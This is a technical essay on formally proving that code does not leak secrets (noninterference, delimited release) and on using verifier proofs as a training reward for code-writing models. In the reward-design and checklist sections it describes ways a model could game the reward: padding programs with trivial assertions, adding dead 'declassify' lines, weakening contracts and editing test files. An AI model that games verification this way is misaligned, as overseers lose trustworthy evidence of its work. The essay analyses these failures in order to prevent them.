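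The tool displays two runs as a counterexample to the second rule. In both, the observer has recommended accepting an article and another reviewer has asked for major revisions, but the editor makes a different decision in each. The difference reveals no secret, because the editor's free choice explains it. The third rule does reveal secret information, because a decision can now come from an article that the observer is not allowed to see.

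Macedo and Pacheco ran the noninterference check with at most three reviewers and three articles, so "holds" means that the tool found no counterexample up to that size. A larger conference could still have one. Small searches are useful because many design mistakes appear in small examples, but as a reward they have the same weakness as testing every table with three addresses. Alloy and TLA+ also check the design rather than the code, so code that a model writes from a correct design can still leak.

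### Proofs about real systems

The most famous proof of information-flow security is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs on the same machine from each other. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle/HOL. Barthe reports that the project also used Isabelle/HOL to prove intransitive noninterference, a version of noninterference that lets information flow only through specified channels.

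A kernel never finishes, so its proof cannot simply compare final outputs. The usual method is unwinding, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in a follow-up to their 1982 paper. It starts with a relation between states, written s ~ t, which means that the observer cannot tell s from t. The proof then needs two facts about single steps, each under some further conditions:

- If s ~ t, then one step from each leads to states that the observer still cannot tell apart.
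- A step that belongs to secret activity leads from s to some s′ with s ~ s′.

Repeating the argument step by step extends it to runs of any length, so unwinding suits a web service that keeps state between requests. The function described earlier gives everyone a neutral reply at first, but answers a repeated request with "a link is already on its way" only if the account exists. A server that has the account and one that doesn't therefore give the same reply to the first request. They give different replies when the request is repeated, so the first fact is false and the proof fails.

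Confidentiality proofs also exist for web applications. Barthe describes a conference management system and a social platform whose developers verified them in Isabelle, using a framework that allows for permitted releases of information. These systems are much closer to the reset function than an operating-system kernel is, but specialists wrote the proofs by hand.

Cryptography also has a tradition of such proofs. The constant-time policy requires two runs with different secret keys to take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. It doesn't require equal outputs, because an encryption function's output has to depend on the key. Barthe and colleagues developed a type system that enforces this policy on assembly programs and verified the type system itself on top of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

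Language models now write proofs of this kind. In November 2026, Verified Garbage (2026) announced an experimental cryptography library of the same name, written entirely by language models. The library runs on six processor families and includes every algorithm that pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, relies on. For each algorithm and processor, the models wrote assembly code and a Lean proof that the code computes the right function and runs in constant time. Constant time is a requirement on how two runs compare, so the project shows that models can prove such requirements across a whole library.

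The developers, who have maintained cryptographic libraries for years, still had to review the formal descriptions of the algorithms and processors by hand, because models wrote those too and an error in them could make a correct proof worthless. Software outside the proof can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding random inputs to a verified implementation of zlib, a compression format, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof had not covered.

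Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to widely used software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that proved security properties of the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report only "over three million" in the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the reader has to trust.

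The properties include authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, in which two phones agree on a key. Cryptographers can state secrecy as the requirement that no attacker ever obtains the key, which is a condition on each run. They can also require that no attacker can tell the real key from a random one, which compares two experiments, as noninterference does. Protocol proofs in symbolic models often use the first form, and those in computational models usually use the second. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs in both kinds of model.

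EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks among the parts that nobody verified. These proofs therefore assume an observer who does not measure timing, whereas Verified Garbage's proofs address at least the most common causes of timing leaks.

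### Turning a proof into a training signal

In Verified Garbage and AlphaProof Code, proofs act as a gate. A model keeps trying until the checker accepts its work, and people use only what passes. Reinforcement learning would go one step further and change the model so that it passes more often. For the reset function, the reward could be

R(y) = u(y) · v(y)

Here u(y) is 1 if program y passes the unit tests and 0 otherwise, and v(y) is 1 if the checker accepts a proof that the two copies always give the same reply. As with paired runs, the unit tests still have to catch a function that never sends mail. The designer writes the assertion, and the model writes the function and any invariants or proof text the verifier requires.

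The designer also has to make sure that incomplete proofs earn no reward. Proof languages let an author leave a gap and continue, for example with `sorry` in Lean, `Admitted` in Rocq or an `assume` statement in Dafny, which is useful while a proof is being written. AlphaProof Code has a stage called gatekeeping to reject proofs with such gaps, and accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

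**Sparse rewards.** A model that rarely completes a proof learns little. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight attempts at the same task contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time. In the other groups every reward is 0, so GRPO makes no update from them. With 64 tasks per training cycle, only about five would contribute, or between nine and ten with groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, even groups of 16 would leave about one useful task per cycle.

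Before training begins, designers can raise the success rate by fine-tuning the model on finished proofs, starting with functions that have no loops, or letting the model read the verifier's error message and try again. The reset function is an easy starting point because the solver can prove `reset_secure` without hints.

**Time limits.** An automatic solver may search for a very long time, so the training software has to stop it. With a limit of 30 seconds per program, checking the 1,024 programs in one of Li and colleagues' training cycles would take up to 8.5 hours on a single processor core, or about eight minutes on 64 cores. A secure program whose proof takes 40 seconds would receive no reward. Renaming a variable may also turn a quick success into a timeout, so some of the reward depends on luck. Training will also favour programs that this solver can prove quickly. This is often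 useful because such programs tend to be simple, but it can also steer training away from good solutions that need a longer proof.

**Partial credit.** An obvious remedy for sparse rewards is to pay for the share of proof obligations that the verifier manages to prove. This is dangerous for noninterference, because one unproved obligation can contain the entire leak. If the verifier proves 49 of 50 obligations for `reset_leaky`, the function earns 0.98, against 1 for a secure one. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 then favours the secure program by a factor of only

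exp((1 − 0.98)/0.1) = e^0.2 ≈ 1.2

With an all-or-nothing reward, the factor is about 22,000. A model could also pad its program with trivial assertions to raise the share. Capping all partial credit at 0.1 avoids most of the harm, because a complete proof then scores at least 0.9 more than an incomplete one. The factor is then e⁹, or about 8,100.

### Re:Form and training with Dafny

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published experiment. It trains models on a verifier's feedback, but not for security. The models receive a finished Dafny program and write its specification. *Re:Form* aims to avoid relying on human examples, which take a lot of work to write. By one estimate it cites, two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

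They first assembled about 20,000 Dafny functions for tasks such as sorting and searching. Only about 1,200 usable examples came from existing Dafny code. Most of the rest started as Python functions, which a language model translated into Dafny and annotated with specifications. The software ran the verifier on each translation and returned any errors to the model, which had up to ten rounds to fix them. Nobody wrote specifications for individual programs by hand.

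Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on these examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the Dafny verifier to evaluate each answer. The models wrote only Dafny, without reasoning in English first. After fine-tuning, even the smallest model was better than the commercial models of the time at writing valid specifications that the verifier accepted.

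The DafnyComp benchmark was built to test whether the skill carried over to harder programs. Its programs chain together several functions from LeetCode problems, so a specification has to account for how the functions affect each other. Reinforcement learning improved results on the benchmark over fine-tuning alone, and the trained models beat all the baselines, including the commercial ones. Those commercial models are all now out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The gain over fine-tuning is more relevant to a reward designer.

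Verification alone was not a sufficient measure of success. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the verifier will accept the correct specification "the result is in the list", but a function that returns the smallest number meets it too. A stronger specification adds that no number in the list is larger than the result. Yan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model's specification was stronger than the reference one, and this share grew during reinforcement learning.

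A reward for noninterference can largely avoid weak specifications, because the designer fixes the assertion that the two replies agree and the model cannot weaken it. But proofs might fail more often, because the model has to find invariants that relate two runs.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a code-writing model on proofs of noninterference. Re:Form shows that a verifier can supply the reward for reinforcement learning even with small models, but each of its contracts describes a single function call. Such a contract can specify the exact reply, as the exact-text test for the reset function does, but it cannot require only that each address have some fixed reply.

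### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Proving properties of software is becoming much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove properties of compiled programs from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification had been impractical for most projects because it took years of expert effort.

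The project started from each library's existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. These tests feed large numbers of generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests. Each proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

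OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives further details. Software converted each fuzz test into a formal specification, and Claude then wrote the proof in Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. No human team could have written them, though the ratio exaggerates the amount of reasoning because machine-written proofs about individual instructions are long-winded.

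Trying to prove these programs safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Claude prepared fixes for them. In a separate exercise, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. The proofs do not cover multithreading, dynamic linking or hardware faults.

"The program never crashes" is a trace property, because a single crashing run violates it. `reset_leaky` never crashes, so it could pass this type of proof check just as it passes unit tests. The project therefore shows how much easier proofs have become to produce, but it does not show that models can prove noninterference for ordinary software on the same scale.

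However, the property in these proofs also rules out failed assertions, and self-composition turns noninterference into an assertion. A developer could write this fuzz test:

```
fuzz_reset(input):
    email, accounts_1, accounts_2 = decode(input)
    reply_1 = reset(email, accounts_1)
    clear_state()
    reply_2 = reset(email, accounts_2)
    assert reply_1 == reply_2
```

A proof that the check never fails on inputs under 64 MB would establish noninterference for all pairs of account tables that fit within that size. The same machinery could in principle attempt this proof, though it would probably be harder than proving memory safety. Ruling out a memory error often requires showing only that an index stays within bounds, whatever values the program is handling. A noninterference proof has to follow every value that affects the reply, including inside any library code the function uses,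 and show that the value is the same in both calls.

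## Writing the specification and checking that it is not empty

A proof about `fuzz_reset` is only as useful as the comparison inside it. If both calls receive the same account table, or if the assertion compares only the status codes, `reset_leaky` passes even though the proof is correct. For each function, someone has to decide which data are secret, what the observer sees, and what the function may reveal about the secrets. Paired-run tests and type checkers depend on the same decisions.

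### Choosing the secrets

It is safest to start by treating everything as secret. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025), a study of timing leaks in software for exchanging encryption keys, describes this default for cryptographic code. Programmers then mark only the inputs and outputs they know to be public.

With this default, mistakes tend to cause false alarms, which somebody will probably investigate. If a designer forgets to mark the email address as public, the paired test changes the address between runs, and a secure reply such as "if ana@example.org has an account, a link is on its way" fails. Marking the account table as public by mistake raises no alarm, because both runs receive the same table and every deterministic program passes, including `reset_leaky`.

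Labels can also be too broad. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* explains that the secret key of a signature scheme often contains public data, such as a hash of the public key. The researchers marked each key as secret in one block, so TIMECOP raised alarms about harmless uses of the public parts. For the PERK scheme, it raised 1,835 alerts that pointed to 22 places in the source code, and the researchers reported one of them to the developers. A reward based on such alerts would penalise many secure programs. The reset function would have the same problem if the account database also stored the website's name, because a test that varied the whole database would reject any secure reply that mentioned the name.

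### Choosing the observer

Bernstein and colleagues studied Kyber, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, which the US has standardised as ML-KEM. Its official reference code avoided branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, so it was secure against an observer who sees only those. But the code also divided secret numbers by 3,329, and many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into multiplication, which avoids the problem, but a common compiler setting for making programs smaller switches this off.

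An attacker who can measure timing could exploit the difference. Bernstein and colleagues recovered the secret key in all ten attempts on a small microcontroller, in about four minutes each. On a Raspberry Pi 2, they used a related flaw to recover the key in all ten attempts within two to four hours.

Stricter versions of the constant-time policy, which also treat the size of the numbers in a division as visible, would have exposed the flaw. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) also describes a weaker observer, who sees which block of memory a program uses but not the exact address. Some programs are secure against this observer but not against the usual one, so the strictest observer is not always the right choice.

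Adding division to the list of visible events does not help if developers make exceptions. After KyberSlash, the developers of a popular checking tool for the programming language Rust added a rule against division. The rule missed a flaw, made public in January 2026, in a Rust library for digital signatures. Tony Arcieri, who maintains the library, suggested in the discussion thread *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705* (Velvindron, 2026) that the project's own exceptions to the rule might be why.

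### A login function that has to reveal one bit

The reset function can hide everything about the account table. A login function cannot, because it has to let the right password in and keep wrong ones out:

```
login(name, guess, passwords):
    if passwords.get(name) == guess:
        return 200, "welcome"
    return 401, "wrong name or password"
```

The secret table `passwords` maps each username to a password. If the username is unknown, the lookup returns nothing, so no guess matches. Status code 401 means the login failed.

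Suppose someone enters the name "ana" and the guess "fox". `login` replies "welcome" if Ana's password is "fox" and "wrong name or password" if it is "owl". The replies differ even though the public inputs are the same, so `login` violates noninterference. Any function that satisfies noninterference must give the same reply whether the guess is right or wrong, so it can't work as a login. If a reward required both noninterference and a working login, every program would fail.

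The remedy is to compare only those runs that agree on the permitted release. Let x be the name and guess, s the password table, and r the information that the function may reveal:

r(x, s) = 1 if the guess is the right password for that name in table s, and 0 otherwise

The weaker requirement is then:

for all x, s and s′: if r(x, s) = r(x, s′), then obs(f(x, s)) = obs(f(x, s′))

This is a form of delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, proposed for programs that have to reveal something. If r is constant, so that the function may reveal nothing, the requirement is ordinary noninterference. For the guess "fox", it works as follows:

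| Ana's password in the two tables | Result of the guess | Must the replies match? |
|---|---|---|
| "fox" and "owl" | Right and wrong | No |
| "owl" and "elk" | Wrong in both | Yes |
| "owl" and no account | Wrong in both | Yes |

`login` meets this requirement. A version that answers "unknown name" when there is no account and "wrong password" when the account exists but the password is wrong fails on the last row of the table. The requirement therefore allows the function to reveal whether a password is right, but not who has an account.

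The same applies to timing. Dunsche and colleagues timed their web server's replies to requests with existing and non-existent usernames, always using an incorrect password. The permitted bit is therefore 0 for every request, so the requirement forbids the difference in timing if the observer can measure time.

A paired-run test needs an extra condition to skip the comparison when r differs. It also needs some pairs in which both guesses are right, which random guessing will almost never produce. The software can construct such a pair by giving Ana the password "fox" in both tables and changing everyone else's. This pair would expose a function that includes another customer's password in its welcome message to Ana.

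The test must compute r from the secrets as they were before the program ran. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with a payroll program that may release only the average salary. A version that leaks Bob's salary overwrites every salary with his and then releases the average. Suppose Bob earns 2 and Ana earns 3 in one run, and they swap salaries in the other. The true average is 2.5 in both runs, so the outputs should match, but this version prints 2 in the first and 3 in the second.

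The designer also has to define releases separately for each function. A registration form may reveal whether an address is taken. If the designer gave the reset function the same permission, the test would compare only tables that agree on whether the address has an account, and `reset_leaky` would pass.

### What, who, where and when

The login requirement limits what the function reveals in one call, but an attacker can call it many times. With a four-digit PIN and no limit on attempts, he will find the right PIN within 10,000 guesses. If the account locks after five wrong guesses, his chance of guessing it is 1 in 2,000.

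Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by four questions:

- **What** information may the system release? The answer may name a fact, such as whether a guess is right, or set a limit on the number of bits.
- **Who** controls the release? Suppose a shop may reveal four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the attacker can choose the digits, four purchases reveal a 16-digit number.
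- **Where** may the release happen? A policy might allow only the password-checking routine to reveal anything about passwords.
- **When** may it happen? A shop might release a software key only after the customer has paid.

The account lock limits when the program may reveal whether a password is right. To check this rule, a designer has to treat a whole series of requests as one run. After five wrong guesses, the program may reveal nothing, so right and wrong passwords must get the same reply. *Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic* (2015) offers a notation for such rules that pairs each released value with a condition. In its example, the public may learn the average of two salaries if someone has entered the right password.

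*The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) objects that the four questions are of very different kinds, and proposes asking them separately at each level of a policy. The questions still help a designer notice what a specification leaves open.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for judging definitions of permitted release. The most important one for a training reward is non-occlusion, which means that a permitted release must not hide another leak. Delimited release violates it. Programmers mark permitted releases in the program with the word `declassify`, and the definition counts every mark, even in code that never runs:

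```
reset_masked(email, accounts):
    if False:
        declassify(email in accounts)
    return reset_leaky(email, accounts)
```

The program never reaches the marked line, but the mark permits the leak. Sabelfeld and Myers's type checker would still reject the function, because it tracks where secret information goes. A paired-run test that took its permissions from the program would accept the function, so a model could earn the reward by adding two lines of dead code. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that programmers could be required to list releases in a separate interface, and a reward designer should require this.

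### Contracts that say too little

Even a correct proof can leave the important behaviour unspecified. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which a "verified" program can fall short, which they call failure surfaces:

- **Surface A:** the verifier rejects the proof.
- **Surface B:** the verifier accepts the proof, but the program's contract does not refer to the intended specification.
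- **Surface C:** the contract refers to the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user wanted.

To test for surface B, they wrote a quick check that requires a Dafny program to have at least one postcondition that mentions a function or predicate from a separate specification file. They then reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code, the verifier checks it, and software translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming puzzles. The last two rows of the table are shares of the accepted programs.

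| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verifier accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, the verifier proved properties such as termination, but not that the program returned the right answer. Most of the HumanEval programs did work, but the evidence for that came from the basic tests, which 92.6% of attempts passed. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, which may explain why the model seldom wrote one.

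The check for surface B is only a rough filter. Vempaty and colleagues point out that it rejects useful postconditions written directly in the program and accepts a named predicate that is always true.

They measured surface C with their own system, which translates verified Dafny code into Rust and enforces the check. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications may be a cause, but faults in the translation or the tests could also explain some failures.

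A program can also pass its tests but have a poor contract. On the second benchmark, Vempaty and colleagues applied stricter checks to 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests. One check turns the postcondition into code and tries it on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 programs (41%) passed every check. Re:Form's models had the same problem with weak specifications.

The self-composed function `reset_twice` can have similar faults. If its final assertion were missing or were `text_1 == text_1`, any reset function that terminates would pass. An assertion that compares only the two status codes relates the runs but still accepts `reset_leaky`. A syntax check can find a missing assertion, but trying the specification on `reset_leaky` finds all three faults.

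Models sometimes change a contract while trying to prove it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions from 60 programs, with the intended behaviour described in plain English or as formal contracts. The models had to add whatever VeriFast, a program verifier, needed for a proof. One 16-line function needed 34 lines of extra specification. The researchers compared eight prompting methods and ten models on a smaller set, then ran the best method with the best three models on all the functions.

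VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. The models preserved the intended preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, so they changed the meaning in about 8%, although nothing rewarded them for it. At that rate, a training cycle with 1,024 programs would have about 80 such changes. If some of those changes made proofs easier, a reward for passing the verifier would reinforce them.

### Bugs outside the proof and errors in the specification

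A proof covers only the parts of a system that appear in it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tests lean-zip, a compression library whose code and proofs were written by AI agents. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. A compressor that leaves files unchanged would satisfy that theorem, but the library also has proofs of properties of the compression method itself.

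Claude then spent a night attacking the library without knowing that anyone had verified it. In about 106 million runs on generated inputs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime mentioned earlier, and a flaw in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

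An argument over libcrux, a cryptography library from the company Cryspen, also concerns errors in specifications. In February 2026, another company, Symbolic Software, published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that nobody had found bugs in libcrux's verified code. One recent bug was in a fallback for certain processors, and another was in an unverified wrapper around older code. He also emphasised that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that Cryspen documents which modules are verified.

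Bhargavan compared this with HACL*, an older library generated from 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years of use, its developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around it.

*Symbolic Software's We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, published the same day as Bhargavan's article, disputes his account. It describes three errors in libcrux's formal material for ML-KEM:

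- The specification of a decompression step rounds incorrectly. When dividing by N, one rounds to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 first. The specification always adds 1,664, which is right for division by 3,329 but wrong for the powers of two in this step. With one setting, decompressing 0 gives 832 instead of 0.
- The specification of encryption omits a conversion, so it adds two polynomials that are in different representations.
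- A lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit, which is false.

According to Symbolic Software, the running code was correct where the two specifications were wrong. The verifier did not detect the mismatch because the project's default settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Yet the project's status page listed modules with these unchecked proofs as fully verified. Symbolic Software also complains that Bhargavan did not mention more serious vulnerabilities, including one that could make another Cryspen library reuse encryption values that must be unique.

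The two accounts differ partly over what counts as verified code. Bhargavan was writing about bugs in programs, while Symbolic Software found errors in the specifications. But if a build skips a module's proofs, the module should not be listed as verified. Bhargavan's company and Symbolic Software both sell security work, so each has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the decompression example.

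A reward built on that specification would have accepted wrong code when the proofs were switched off, and with them on it would have rejected the correct decompression routine and accepted one that turned 0 into 832.

### Assumptions that no pair of runs meets

A relation between runs usually begins with an assumption, such as "if the public inputs are equal". If no two runs with different secrets meet the assumption, every program passes.

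This can happen by accident with passwords. Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a designer labels the hash public, because it would be visible in a stolen database, and labels the password secret. A paired test then needs two different passwords with the same hash. Good hash functions make such pairs practically impossible to find, so the test has nothing to compare, and even a function that prints the password would pass.

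Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same problem with delimited release. If a program may release a password's hash, the definition also lets it release the password whenever no other password has that hash, because the definition doesn't account for how hard it is to recover the password from the hash. For the login function, the designer can avoid this by keeping the hash secret and letting the function reveal only whether the guess is correct.

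*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a mathematical example of an impossible assumption. Researchers asked a language model to translate the step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The step was deliberately wrong, since the correct number is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

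The order of quantifiers can also make a requirement empty. Take the version of noninterference that uses a single function g:

there exists g such that, for all x and s, obs(f(x, s)) = g(x)

Someone might accidentally write:

for all x and s, there exists g such that obs(f(x, s)) = g(x)

This version allows a different g for each secret, so every program satisfies it. For `reset_leaky`, g can be the constant function "link sent" when the address has an account and the constant function "no such account" when it does not.

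Language models do confuse the order of quantifiers. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how Claude translated about 30 pages of cryptographic arguments into Lean for the company Succinct. Claude kept swapping "for all" and "there exists" in the definitions. It also made the attackers too weak by leaving out information that a real attacker would have at that stage. A specification for the reset function would have the same weakness if its observer could not read the reply.

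### A checklist for the specification

A designer can check for these failures before training begins:

1. **Plant a leak and confirm that the check rejects it.** There should be at least one leak for each thing the observer sees. `reset_leaky` tests the reply's text, a version that returns 404 for unknown addresses tests the status, and `reset_secure` tests timing if the observer has a clock. Bernstein and colleagues did something similar after extending TIMECOP to look for division. They ran it on the old Kyber code, and it found every division that KyberSlash exploits.
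2. **Confirm that the check accepts a program known to be secure.** `reset_uniform` should pass, and so should versions with different wording. Trying `login` would show at once that strict noninterference is too strong for it.
3. **Show that some pair of runs meets the assumptions.** For `login`, the designer can print two tables in which Ana's password is "owl" and "elk", along with the guess "fox". If he labels the hashes public and the passwords secret, he will not be able to produce a pair.
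4. **Keep the specification out of the trained model's reach.** The model should submit only the reset function, which the training software then inserts into a fixed copy of `reset_twice`. Labels, permitted releases and build settings also belong outside the model's workspace, since models have learned to edit test files for reward. Like `assume` statements, Dafny's attributes for switching off verification should disqualify a program.
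5. **Have a person read the trusted definitions.** For the reset function, these include the labels, the observer and the assertion. The reader should check, for example, that `obs` contains both the status and the text, and that no one has swapped the quantifiers.

Software can help with the third check. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) presents FOLHyper, a tool that searches for a set of runs satisfying requirements written in HyperLTL. It can detect a conflict between an information-flow requirement and a description of what the program should do. It can also determine whether one requirement implies another, so a designer could check that a revised specification still rules out everything the old one did.

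The question must be precise, however. Strict noninterference conflicts with a working login, but a set containing only one run satisfies both because there is no second run to compare. The designer must therefore require the set to contain one run with a right guess and one with a wrong guess, both with the same public input. Similarly, *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) notes that a requirement on several runs may be easy to satisfy by itself, sometimes with a single run, and become difficult only when combined with the rest of the system's specification.

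Reading the definitions takes longer for larger systems. Dalal reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require an audit of a thousand lines of Lean. Claude built a page that showed each English statement beside its formal version, and the team found most of the errors only after that. Dalal recommends writing the trusted definitions by hand and using the model only for proofs.

Permitted releases of secret data need the same attention. In the cryptographic library that Bernstein and colleagues use as an example, programmers have to convert a secret number to a public one with an explicit `declassify` before they can divide it or compare it with another, and someone has to audit each use. Two versions of Kyber fail TIMECOP. A third passes because it has an extra line that declassifies the condition for repeating a random draw, and no checker can determine whether that declassification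 is justified.

### Whether cheaper proofs only move the work

As language models make proofs easier to produce, the specification may become the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that it already has. They were responding to a report by Claude Code's creator that had drawn attention to TLA+ and described 16 sets of fixes. They agree that the bugs were real, but argue that a proof shows little about a program if nobody has checked the model of the program or the statement to prove.

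There is evidence that language models often write specifications that do not match the intended meaning or the actual code. One agent wrote Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the description from a well-known paper on the general method. Descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the actual code. Rewarding an agent for completing proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove.

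Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a claim about every run of a program is harder to check than a bug report. A computer can check the proof, but a person still has to review the definitions and the model of the machine, and a mistake in any of these can undermine the claim. Readers used to trust that a verified system had a meaningful specification because experts had staked their reputations on years of work. Now that proofs take little work to produce, Keles says people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties have been proved.

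Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall, and one reply is that moving the work also reduces it. Dalal agrees that the definitions took most of the human effort, but estimates that the whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper. Formalising a paper by hand often takes ten times as long as writing it. Dalal's estimate comes from one company's work on one project. The project also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a stronger privacy guarantee for one protocol than the protocol provided.

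Another reply is that careful experts seldom get specifications wrong. HACL* supports this, with only two specification errors in nine years, but the libcrux errors show that nobody finds mistakes in a specification if the proofs never run. Having models review specifications would save time, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which the models missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Proofs also remain the harder part in some settings. In the VeriFast study, models preserved the intended contract far more often than they completed the proof. Fan and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier. The best model in that study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may do better.

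Designers can also reuse specifications. Anthropic and Theorem proved the same no-crash property for programs from 123 libraries without writing a new requirement for each. Noninterference is also reusable because its formula stays the same and only the secrets, observer and permitted releases change. Those choices still depend on each function's purpose, which Keles expects to be hardest to formalise in software close to the user.

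The amount of work depends on how much the designer can reuse. Yao and colleagues trained on 994 tasks. Choosing the secrets, observer and releases for that many tasks would take about 166 hours if each took ten minutes. Writing a full specification for each would take almost 4,400 hours, at the rate of 220 hours for 50 beginner-level programs.
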